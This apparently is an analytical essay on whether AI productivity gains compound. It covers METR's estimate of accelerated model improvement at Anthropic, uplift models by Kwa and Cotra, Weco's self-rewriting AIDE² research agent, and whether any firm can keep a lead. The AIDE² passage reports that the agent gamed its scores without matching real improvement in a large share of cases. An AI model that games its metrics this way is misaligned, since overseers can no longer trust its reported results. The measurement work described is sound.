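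Releasing more apps also may not lead to more use. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the agents arrived to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people just haven't found them.

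The number of apps that find a small audience may still have grown. If the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month, the number with at least ten ratings would rise by only a third, from 8,400 to 11,200.

### Startups that looked for a better process

Many organisations add AI to their existing processes. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested what happens when firms look for a different process, using an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. Every startup got access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also got case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI. The others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

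The startups with the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the other startups, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. They sought 39.5% less outside investment and no more staff than the others, so hiring alone doesn't explain their higher revenue. One startup used AI to classify jobs, check that its bids followed the rules, and set its prices. It went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme without hiring any technical staff.

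Both groups had AI, so these figures measure the added effect of the case studies, not the effect of AI itself. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of redesign, and its result is encouraging.

The 1.9 is an average, though, and the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups. For example, if 90 startups earned $1,000 each and ten earned $40,000 each, doubling the revenue of only those ten would raise the average 1.8-fold. A typical startup may therefore have gained far less than the average suggests. Ten weeks is also too short to know which gains will last.

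The director should be careful about expecting anything similar. A startup can reorganise quickly because it has few routines to give up, but a laboratory with 90 researchers has equipment, safety rules and people who trained for years to do one part of the job.

### When output falls first

Moving 35 preparers to the bench takes training. Suppose it lasts three months, during which the 35 finish no studies and five experienced bench workers only teach. Output falls from 45 studies a week to 40, then rises to 80 when the training ends. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because its graph looks roughly like the letter J. Part of the fall is a matter of accounting, since the 40 people teaching or learning are building a larger bench team, but the organisation's figures count only finished studies.

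If the new tools don't work, output may also fall to 40, and for three months the director would see the same figures as in a J-curve. In a J-curve, though, the organisation gets something in return for the lost output that the director can inspect, such as people who can now run an experiment unaided, and output rises once they start work. Writing down the expected date and size of that rise beforehand helps, because otherwise any failure could be mistaken for the low point of a J-curve.

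The best evidence on whole firms comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) links surveys for 2017 and 2021, produced with the US Census Bureau, to financial records for tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. The surveys predate ChatGPT, so they cover earlier kinds of AI, such as systems that inspect products for faults.

At first, plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher were 1.33% less productive than otherwise similar ones. This could understate the harm, because plants that expect to benefit most from AI tend to adopt it first. To allow for that, McElheran and colleagues used data on which plants named a lack of AI skills as an obstacle to adoption, and the estimated loss grew to about 44%.

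That number is fragile. McElheran and colleagues had put the loss at around 60 percentage points in an April 2025 draft. The estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the skills, and they don't regard it as typical of the digitally advanced businesses that would have adopted AI anyway. It also assumes that a lack of AI skills is connected with productivity only through AI adoption, which is hard to believe completely. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because the effect was negative on average across a range of methods.

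There are signs that the plants were reorganising and not just struggling with bad tools. Those using AI bought more industrial robots, held more half-finished goods and cut jobs. Early adopters later grew faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. For firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years, while manufacturing as a whole lost 1.5% of its jobs.

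This later growth includes only the businesses that survived, which can create an apparent upturn even if AI has no effect on average. Suppose ten plants adopt AI, and five grow by 10% while five shrink by 10%. Average growth is zero, but if two of the shrinking plants close, the average for the remaining eight is 2.5%. McElheran and colleagues also don't know the exact year each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they can't say when the gains overtook the losses or follow one plant through the whole curve.

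Some of the early loss was probably avoidable. At older plants, about half of it was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as tracking production targets. Dropping such practices is not a fault in the tools or a sensible investment in using them. If the director's bench team stopped recording failed experiments while it learned the new system, output might stay low long after the training ended.

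METR's ten returning developers also went from slower to faster, which looks like a small J-curve. They had more practice by then, but they also had better models and could avoid tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR's experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Whether one gain speeds up the next

This evidence supports the first premise reasonably well. AI probably raised the output of many software teams by late 2025, and some startups gained much more by reorganising around it. If a 30% rise in releases meant 30% more useful software, the gain would easily outweigh the output a software company lost by moving a tenth of its staff to toolmaking. But these studies measure the level of output with AI, so they provide almost no evidence about whether an organisation that has made one gain achieves the next one sooner.

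Demirer and colleagues come closest to following a gain over time. They separately analysed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The increase in these developers' commits shrank and then levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were the leading Claude models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. Among early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model hardly changed during the study, the increase didn't grow after the initial jump. The later growth among Claude Code users therefore seems to have come mainly from a better rented model rather than from the developers' own learning. Anyone who saw only the rising number of commits could have mistaken it for compounding. Teams that report getting faster every week could be making the same mistake, since their models were improving too.

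METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of the problems with METR's earlier experiments. Nobody had to work without AI, and everyone did the same task. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8× speed-up.

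In the pilot, a better AI sped up work on AI tools, which is one step in a feedback loop. But the participants hadn't built Fable 5, and the pilot didn't test whether their faster program led to a better model. To test the whole loop, a study would have to compare tools that the toolmakers had made themselves.

Suppose 20 organisations like the director's agree to take part in a two-year experiment. They keep the same number of toolmakers, the same computing budget and the same underlying model, so that outside improvements can't affect the result. Every three months the toolmakers finish a new set of tools for their researchers. In ten of the organisations, chosen at random, the toolmakers also use the new tools in their own work, while in the other ten they keep using the tools they had on the first day.

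Before the study starts, outside experts write a large stock of toolmaking tasks and sort them into sets of equal difficulty. The toolmakers do a different set each quarter, in random order, and judges who don't know who did the work check the results. If the time for a set falls from 100 hours to 90 and stays there, the tools gave a one-off gain, but if it keeps falling, the toolmakers' gains are compounding. Steady and accelerating growth can look alike for the first few quarters, which is one reason to run the study for two years. The organisations with the old tools show how much of the improvement comes from practice.

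Tasks of equal difficulty can't show whether real improvements get harder to find, so the study also has to measure how much each new set of tools helps the researchers. A random half of the researchers could get each set immediately and the other half three months later. Comparing the two groups gives the size of each gain, and dividing each gain by the previous one gives k, the reinvestment factor.

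The study would need far more tasks than METR's first trial, which had 246 and an uncertainty of about 18 percentage points either way. Distinguishing a 10% gain from a 5% gain would require reducing that uncertainty to about 2.5 points. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so this would take roughly 13,000 tasks. At two hours each, that is more than 13 years of full-time work to measure a single round of tools. METR's newer design might need far fewer tasks, because standard tasks vary less than real ones.

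Recruiting might be even harder. The organisations would have to go two years without a better model, and METR has found that many developers won't work without AI on half of their tasks for $50 an hour. The director could run a smaller version alone by keeping a copy of the first year's tools and a sealed set of 40 tasks. Every six months the toolmakers would do five of the tasks with the old tools and five with the new ones, running both on the same model. After two years the director could probably tell whether the toolmakers had become several times faster, but not whether they had become 10% faster.

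## What is measured inside AI developers

An AI developer comes close to running the director's experiment on itself, because it uses its own product as a tool. If the second and third premises hold anywhere, they should hold there. Most published figures measure how fast staff feel they work or how much code they produce, which covers only one step in the loop. There is less evidence on whether the models then improve faster, and hardly anyone has tested whether an improved tool is better at making the next improvement.

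### Impressions and code counts

In a 2026 essay for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark wrote about recursive self-improvement, the industry's term for AI that helps to build better versions of itself. They reported that the company's contributors merged (added to a shared program) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Most of the rise was recent. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who analysed the figures, put output per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

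Staff estimates of the uplift from AI also rose. In an internal survey in March, the median respondent reported a fourfold uplift with Claude Mythos Preview, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues used but distrusted. By November, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), staff were informally reporting an uplift of about twelvefold with Anthropic's internal models.

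In May, METR published a criticism of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had cited in a February report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the survey. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but on the basis of other evidence. The fourfold survey came later, so these faults may not all apply to it. But METR's objection that people find it hard to judge their own uplift applies to any such survey. In METR's first trial, developers felt faster while AI was slowing them down.

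Anthropic didn't take the survey at face value. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, it put the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall progress. The survey and this assessment could both be right, because a researcher can get four times as much done while the company as a whole waits for chips.

### What eight times as much code is worth

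Kwa tried to work out how much faster research goes when code output rises eightfold. By uplift he means how much faster researchers would have to become at everything they do to get the same benefit. His simplest model, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, multiplies two kinds of work together:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, which is roughly what people he asks find reasonable. If AI raises the amount of code eightfold and helps with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83, because each of the three doublings of code raises output by 41%.

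Amdahl's law would allow at most a twofold gain for a job that is half coding, because it assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. A Cobb-Douglas model lets extra code replace some of the other work. For example, a researcher might run all ten versions of an experiment instead of spending time deciding which one to run.

Nobody knows how far code can replace thinking in AI research, so Kwa tried a range of assumptions.

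| How easily code replaces other work | Speed-up in coding needed for 8× the code | Share of time then spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code is a poor replacement for other work, sensible researchers spend less time coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only by writing it enormously faster, which leaves most of their week for that other work. If code is a good replacement, they code nearly all day, and a fourfold speed-up is enough. These effects cancel partly by luck, because they do so almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight. If AI helps more with unimportant code than important code, as seems likely, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

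These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though the uncertainty is large. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the eightfold rise becomes 4.4-fold, and Kwa's uplift drops to about 2. If half of the remaining code is also useless, the simplest formula gives an uplift of only 1.5. Kwa mentions programs that people at METR made because they were easy to make, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. His central estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

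Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub developers suggests that Kwa's simplest formula can overstate uplift. The developers wrote 17 times as many lines of code, which the formula would convert to a fourfold uplift, but they published only 1.3 times as many releases. The comparison is loose, since research code may never be released and a count of releases doesn't measure their quality. But if researchers at Anthropic also write code mainly because it has become easy and fun, the formula will overestimate their uplift too.

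Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to convert researchers' uplift into a speed-up of the company's R&D. The formula gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, so an uplift of 2.83 speeds up R&D by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. The survey's fourfold uplift would give 2.1, which is hard to reconcile with a speed-up "well short of" a doubling. Either the staff overestimated their uplift or the formula gives labour too much weight.

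### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Finding out whether faster researchers lead to faster progress requires measuring the models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and Anthropic's own forecasts. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they didn't try the unreleased models themselves. METR's only payment was free use of Claude, mostly for analysing data.

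METR's public estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated models by when most employees could use them, to put unreleased and public models on the same timeline. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

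The estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR's overall judgement is "around twice", though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

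The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. If AI mostly helps Anthropic improve its models at such tasks, progress on messier work may have sped up much less. The benchmarks also contain fewer and fewer questions that Anthropic's models can't answer, which makes the newest scores less reliable.

The largest problem is that most of the evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed more than half of what METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can check the benchmark trend but have to trust METR for the rest.

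There are some reasons to trust METR's finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, remarks that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't confirming what it already believed. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

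Anthropic had already kept a more detailed estimate private. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

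### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace went from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training runs did not cause the acceleration. METR saw the data behind the 80%, which are among those that Anthropic withheld, so its guess is some evidence, though not a measurement.

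Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, argues that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to supply half the progress. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2.

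Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speed-up in finding better methods, to allow for some uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, the labour uplift has to be the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises this estimate to about ten times to account for the easy ideas that researchers have already used up.

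Cotra's tenfold uplift is close to the twelvefold uplift that staff report, but the two differ in both the kind and the quality of evidence behind them. Cotra's figure comes from METR's estimate plus a few assumptions, and it is sensitive to that estimate. With the 1.4 that METR found when it included other developers, and the same half-and-half split, methods improve 1.8 times as fast and the labour uplift is about 3.2, not far from the 2.8 that Kwa got from the code. The public evidence therefore fits either a threefold or a tenfold uplift, depending mostly on which benchmark trend one believes.

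Either figure supports the second premise. Anthropic's models appear to help the people who make them, and a good part of that help seems to lead to faster improvement. The evidence for the third premise is weaker.

### Why a year of faster progress may not last

A single improvement in research tools can speed up progress for a year and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues start from trends in which research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. If the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to effort divided by efficiency, progress gets harder as efficiency rises. Under these assumptions, an AI that multiplied research effort by 3.5 overnight and never got any better would speed up progress only temporarily.

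Progress first runs at 3.5 times its old pace. But researchers use up the easier improvements sooner, so the pace falls to 1.3 times the old one after a year and 1.1 times after two. It averages 1.9 times the old pace over the first year, the same as METR's estimate.

If AI initially multiplies research effort by 1.9, and this multiplier grows 2.7-fold during the year, to about 5, the pace of progress stays at 1.9 throughout. Cotra makes the same point without these numbers, arguing that the uplift must keep growing to sustain a faster pace. This case and the one-off jump can produce the same one-year average, so telling them apart requires checking whether progress was still fast at the end of the year.

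Mowshowitz thinks the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no other change of pace. The internal models' scores make that explanation hard to maintain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump followed by a steeper trend also fits well. The jump came when Anthropic moved from Opus to the larger Mythos family, and the trend after it was 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, the acceleration is real and has lasted, but it is smaller than METR's headline figure, and part of the year's gain came from a larger model.

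Even a lasting acceleration need not be self-sustaining. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year. Suppose that in one year AI raises the labour uplift from 2 to 4 while computing power triples. By Greenblatt's weights, the better AI multiplies effective research effort by about 1.5 and the new chips multiply it by about 1.6, for a combined factor of about 2.4. If Anthropic added no chips that year, its research effort would grow by about 50% instead of 140%. METR found that *faster growth* in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this doesn't show that Anthropic could have accelerated without the ordinary growth.

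More staff and more money also speed up AI development. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

Combined revenue could accelerate like this even if each company were growing at a steady rate. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. To use invented figures, if one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The same could happen inside the director's organisation if one team's tools improved faster than another's.

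Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their model using public figures from before METR's visit. They estimated that Anthropic gained roughly 9% more research per index point, while self-sustaining growth needed about 15%. METR has since reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is important for the third premise, but it is one of the findings whose details Anthropic removed.

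Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. Cunningham and colleagues needed figures like those on computing power but couldn't find them. During METR's visit, however, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between safety and capabilities.

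In December Anthropic's chief science officer published another measure, the trend in pretraining loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. It doesn't depend on anyone's choice of benchmark questions, but it misses whatever later stages of training add, including much of the coding skill that makes a model useful to the company's researchers.

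### An agent that rewrites its own code

The company Weco AI has tested the loop more directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system of two research agents. The inner agent gets a working program, a way of scoring it and a fixed budget in dollars. It tries one change after another and submits the version it rates best. The outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it does better on test data withheld from the inner agent.

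The rewrites change the harness, the code around a language model that controls what it tries next, what it keeps in memory and how it checks its work. The models and the budget stayed the same throughout, so this evidence has a great advantage over the evidence from Anthropic: the gains can't come from a better model or more spending.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them set a new record. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had spent two years building, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two repeat runs also made progress, but with only two accepted rewrites in one and four in the other.

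A good engineer would suggest several of the changes. The original agent always built on its best solution so far. The rewritten one keeps several approaches going and starts a new branch from its best solution every five steps, which makes it less likely to get stuck. It also reads a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the whole record, which on some tasks made the text it sends to the model about 50 times shorter. One new rule was supposed to stop it from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on other tasks, they found that it had never changed a choice.

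The gains carried over to tasks not used in the selection. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat Weco's human-built one. One benchmark involved speeding up progress on a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem new to the system. The final agent also cheated less when it wrote low-level programs for training models. It raised its score without a matching real improvement in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the original agent and 39% for the human-built one.

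However, an intermediate version from the 47th attempt did better than the final one on two of the four outside benchmarks, including the weather model. So the last two accepted rewrites raised the score the system was selecting for without making the agent better at everything.

The successful rewrites were attempts 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which shows no sign that improvements came faster as the agent got better. But the main run couldn't have shown this kind of compounding, because the outer agent, which did the rewriting, was Weco's human-built one throughout, and none of the improved agents took over that role.

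Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They let the agent from the 47th attempt take over as the outer agent and compared it with the human-built outer agent. Each agent drove three runs of 50 attempts from the same starting point. The test is a small version of the experiment with 20 organisations.

The improved agent and the human-built one finished with almost the same average score, 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 attempts, and the human-built one after about 40. If that difference is real, the loop halves the number of attempts needed, which would be a large gain to reinvest. But with three runs per agent, the difference could easily be chance. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much. They conclude that the improved agent was not obviously worse than the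 human-built one at improving agents, which is necessary for compounding but far from sufficient.

### Engineering and invention

Weco's staff gave AIDE² a great deal of help by choosing the tasks, designing the scoring and building the agent that did the rewriting. In 2026, Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues ran tests of AI research in which AI had to do more of the thinking.

In Epoch AI's test, the best attempt at a new training method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the other model achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so they had less to invent. If the human method had saved a developer $10 million on a training run, the first two models' methods would have saved $1.5 million and $200,000. Saving $1.5 million is worthwhile if the AI can find the method cheaply, but the developer would still need its researchers to find the rest. The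 agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering but had the same weakness.

These results don't contradict METR's. An AI that can't come up with a good idea can still save weeks of work for someone who has one, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview says that the acceleration was mostly in engineering, not research judgement. Anthropic's researchers told METR in the autumn that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Chan and Huamani report that the researchers also described "signs of life", which might mean that such contributions are coming soon. Anthropic's staff also use unreleased models, so tests on public models probably understate what the company's AI can do.

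For now, the loop at AI developers still needs people to do part of the work. Unless AI gets better at that part, the third premise depends on how long there is enough engineering left for AI to speed up.

### An organisation that rents its models

Anthropic's loop depends on its own work improving the models it uses. The director's ten toolmakers rent their model, so their work does nothing to improve it. METR's doubled pace is therefore good news for the director's output but has little bearing on whether the organisation's own gains will compound.

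Some of the evidence on uplift carries over if we adjust for how much of the job is coding. Suppose that AI also multiplies the code written at the director's organisation by eight, and that all of it is useful. Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 5.3 for toolmakers who spend 80% of their time coding, and 1.5 for malaria researchers who spend 20% of theirs. Under Amdahl's law, which assumes that code can't replace lab work, the malaria researchers could gain at most 25%. The lower figure seems more accurate for laboratory work, because writing more code doesn't make parasites grow faster.

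Weco's work on AIDE² is a better example for the director than Anthropic's. Like the director's organisation, Weco used other companies' models, and its gains came entirely from changing the code around them, which any organisation can do. A charity could try this on the program that searches its literature or the one that reads its microscope images. It would need a few hundred examples with known answers, some of them hidden from the agent that changes the code, and a score that a computer can calculate quickly.

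Most of the director's problems have no such score. An agent can test 99 versions of an image reader in a week, but if each test of a vaccine candidate takes three months, 99 tests in a row would take almost 25 years. The toolmakers could have the agent optimise something quicker to measure, such as how well a tool predicts the results of past experiments, but they would have to check from time to time that better predictions still led to better experiments.

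The rewritten code also has to be maintained. Srikanth and colleagues warn that their agents are complex and hard to interpret, and that nobody knows which parts are necessary and which are left over from earlier rewrites. A developer with hundreds of engineers can manage this, but in a team of ten, someone may have to spend a month finding out why the image reader fails on a new microscope.

Organisations that rent AI models also have to wait for them. Brinsa points out that by the time the public sees a new model, the developer's own staff may already be using its successor.

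## Whether one organisation can keep its lead

An organisation that has to wait for other people's models will struggle to satisfy the fourth premise, that it keeps its gains while others do not catch up, because most of its progress comes from outside and its rivals can buy the same progress. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, Yudkowsky used this point to explain why Engelbart's laboratory could never have pulled far ahead of the world. If an organisation creates only 1% of the progress it uses, then making its own staff 50% more productive speeds up its total progress by 0.5%. He expected a gain that small to be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, because companies and universities routinely waste more than 10% of their scientists' potential by putting obstacles in their way.

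The result depends heavily on the organisation's share.

| Share of its progress that the organisation makes itself | Speed-up from a 50% internal gain | Lead after ten years | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 18 days | 0.012 |
| 10% | 5% | 6 months | 0.12 |
| 50% | 25% | 2.5 years | 0.6 |

The lead is the time rivals would need to reach the organisation's current position if they continued at the old pace and copied nothing. The last column assumes that k, the reinvestment factor, would be 1.2 in an organisation that made all of its own progress. Only the share of progress an organisation makes itself can feed back, so k shrinks in proportion to that share. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear pile in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction. With these numbers, k exceeds 1 only if the organisation makes more than 83% of its own progress.

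Nobody has measured these shares, so matching them to real organisations is guesswork. The director's organisation is probably near 1%, since it rents its models and buys its computers and most of its software. Weco may be nearer 10%, since it improved its own research agent but not the models that run it. Anthropic might be around 50%, since it develops many of its own methods but buys its chips, and Cotra calculated on the assumption that better methods and more computing power each supplied half of the progress. Google should be higher because it also designs its own AI chips, although other companies manufacture them.

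An organisation can raise its share by doing more itself, and Yudkowsky thought this made a compounding lead more likely. If AI agents could write the software the director now buys, the share might rise from 1% to 10% without any hiring. But rivals could use the same agents in the same way.

### What makes the gap between competitors wider or narrower

Hanson had considered the question more generally a few days earlier. He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and listed 15 factors that affect how far the best firm gets ahead of the others. The table shows how some of them apply to AI.

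| Factor | Effect on the gap | AI tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative advantage: past wins help a firm win again | Widens | A better model earns money and helps to build the next one |
| Lumpy design: a few crucial choices decide quality | Widens | One new training method can outweigh hundreds of small fixes |
| Legal barriers to sharing | Widens | US export controls restrict the chips that Chinese developers can buy |
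| Information leaks | Narrows | Papers, departing staff, and the answers a model gives its users |
| Shared standards, which make leaks easier to use | Narrows | Superpowers runs on the coding tools of rival companies |
| Firms that supply one another | Narrows | Google sells computing power to Anthropic, a competitor |
| Many niches | Lets more firms survive | A malaria laboratory and a law firm need different tools |

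One form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its competitors on Earth, but farming and industry produced much smaller differences between winners and losers. Hanson attributed the smaller differences mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people shared more standards.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added several factors. One was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement. He focused mostly on this and cumulative advantage, which he thought explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood "recursivity", and he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. The measurements from Anthropic and Weco support Yudkowsky in that AI now clearly helps to improve AI, but they don't yet show that the leader gains more from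 this than its competitors do.

### How gains reach competitors

When a developer releases a better model for rent, the director and every competing laboratory can start using it on the same day. If it makes everyone 20% more productive, a laboratory that was 8% ahead of its rival stays 8% ahead, unless the new model can do by itself what the ten toolmakers spent a year building tools to do.

Staff take their knowledge with them when they leave, as English and Rulifson did when they went from Engelbart's laboratory to Xerox. But that knowledge may not be enough for their new organisation to catch up. Former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines Lab, but the forecasting company FutureSearch reports that in October 2026 the lab's best models scored 25 and 26 on an index where the top five scored between 54 and 58. The phone maker Xiaomi scored 46 with an open-weight model, which anyone can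 download and run on their own computers. FutureSearch considers matching the scale of established developers a severe obstacle for all such challengers.

Publishing a method saves competitors from having to find it themselves, though they still have to make it work on their own systems. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence to avoid helping competitors in this way.

Competitors can also learn from a model through distillation, without knowing how its developer built it. They give the model many tasks, collect its answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. The developer can close suspicious accounts and hide the model's written reasoning, but it can't hide the answers from paying customers. The director's tools are harder to copy this way if only the 90 researchers use them.

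A developer can prevent distillation by keeping its best model for its own staff, but then customers can't pay for it or report its faults. Other developers may not be far behind anyway. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was offered only to selected organisations, with OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was clearly better at turning known software flaws into working attacks, scoring 57% against 41%. The two were almost equal at rewriting programs in another language, at 80% and 78%, and GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on a set of hacking puzzles.

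### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI has tracked which model scored highest on its capabilities index since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. The 17 models that led from then until June 2026 held first place for a median of about seven weeks.

Epoch AI's count makes developers' leads look a little shorter than they are, because it tracks models and not developers. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days. Epoch AI also counts a new leader when the difference in scores is too small to be statistically significant. Still, no developer has since matched GPT-4's lead of nearly a year.

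The lag between the leading model and the best open-weight model shows how long a capability takes to become available to everyone. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have the higher score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another index and counted back to the day when a public closed model first reached the same score. The lag seems to be longer for computer security. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts it at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

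| Open-weight model | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best available, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3, computer security only, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |

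Part of the variation comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model came out in those 29 days.

The choice of test matters more. On a public test of repairing software, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch AI thinks the developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. If so, a laboratory that switched to one of these models could end up further behind than the four-month average.

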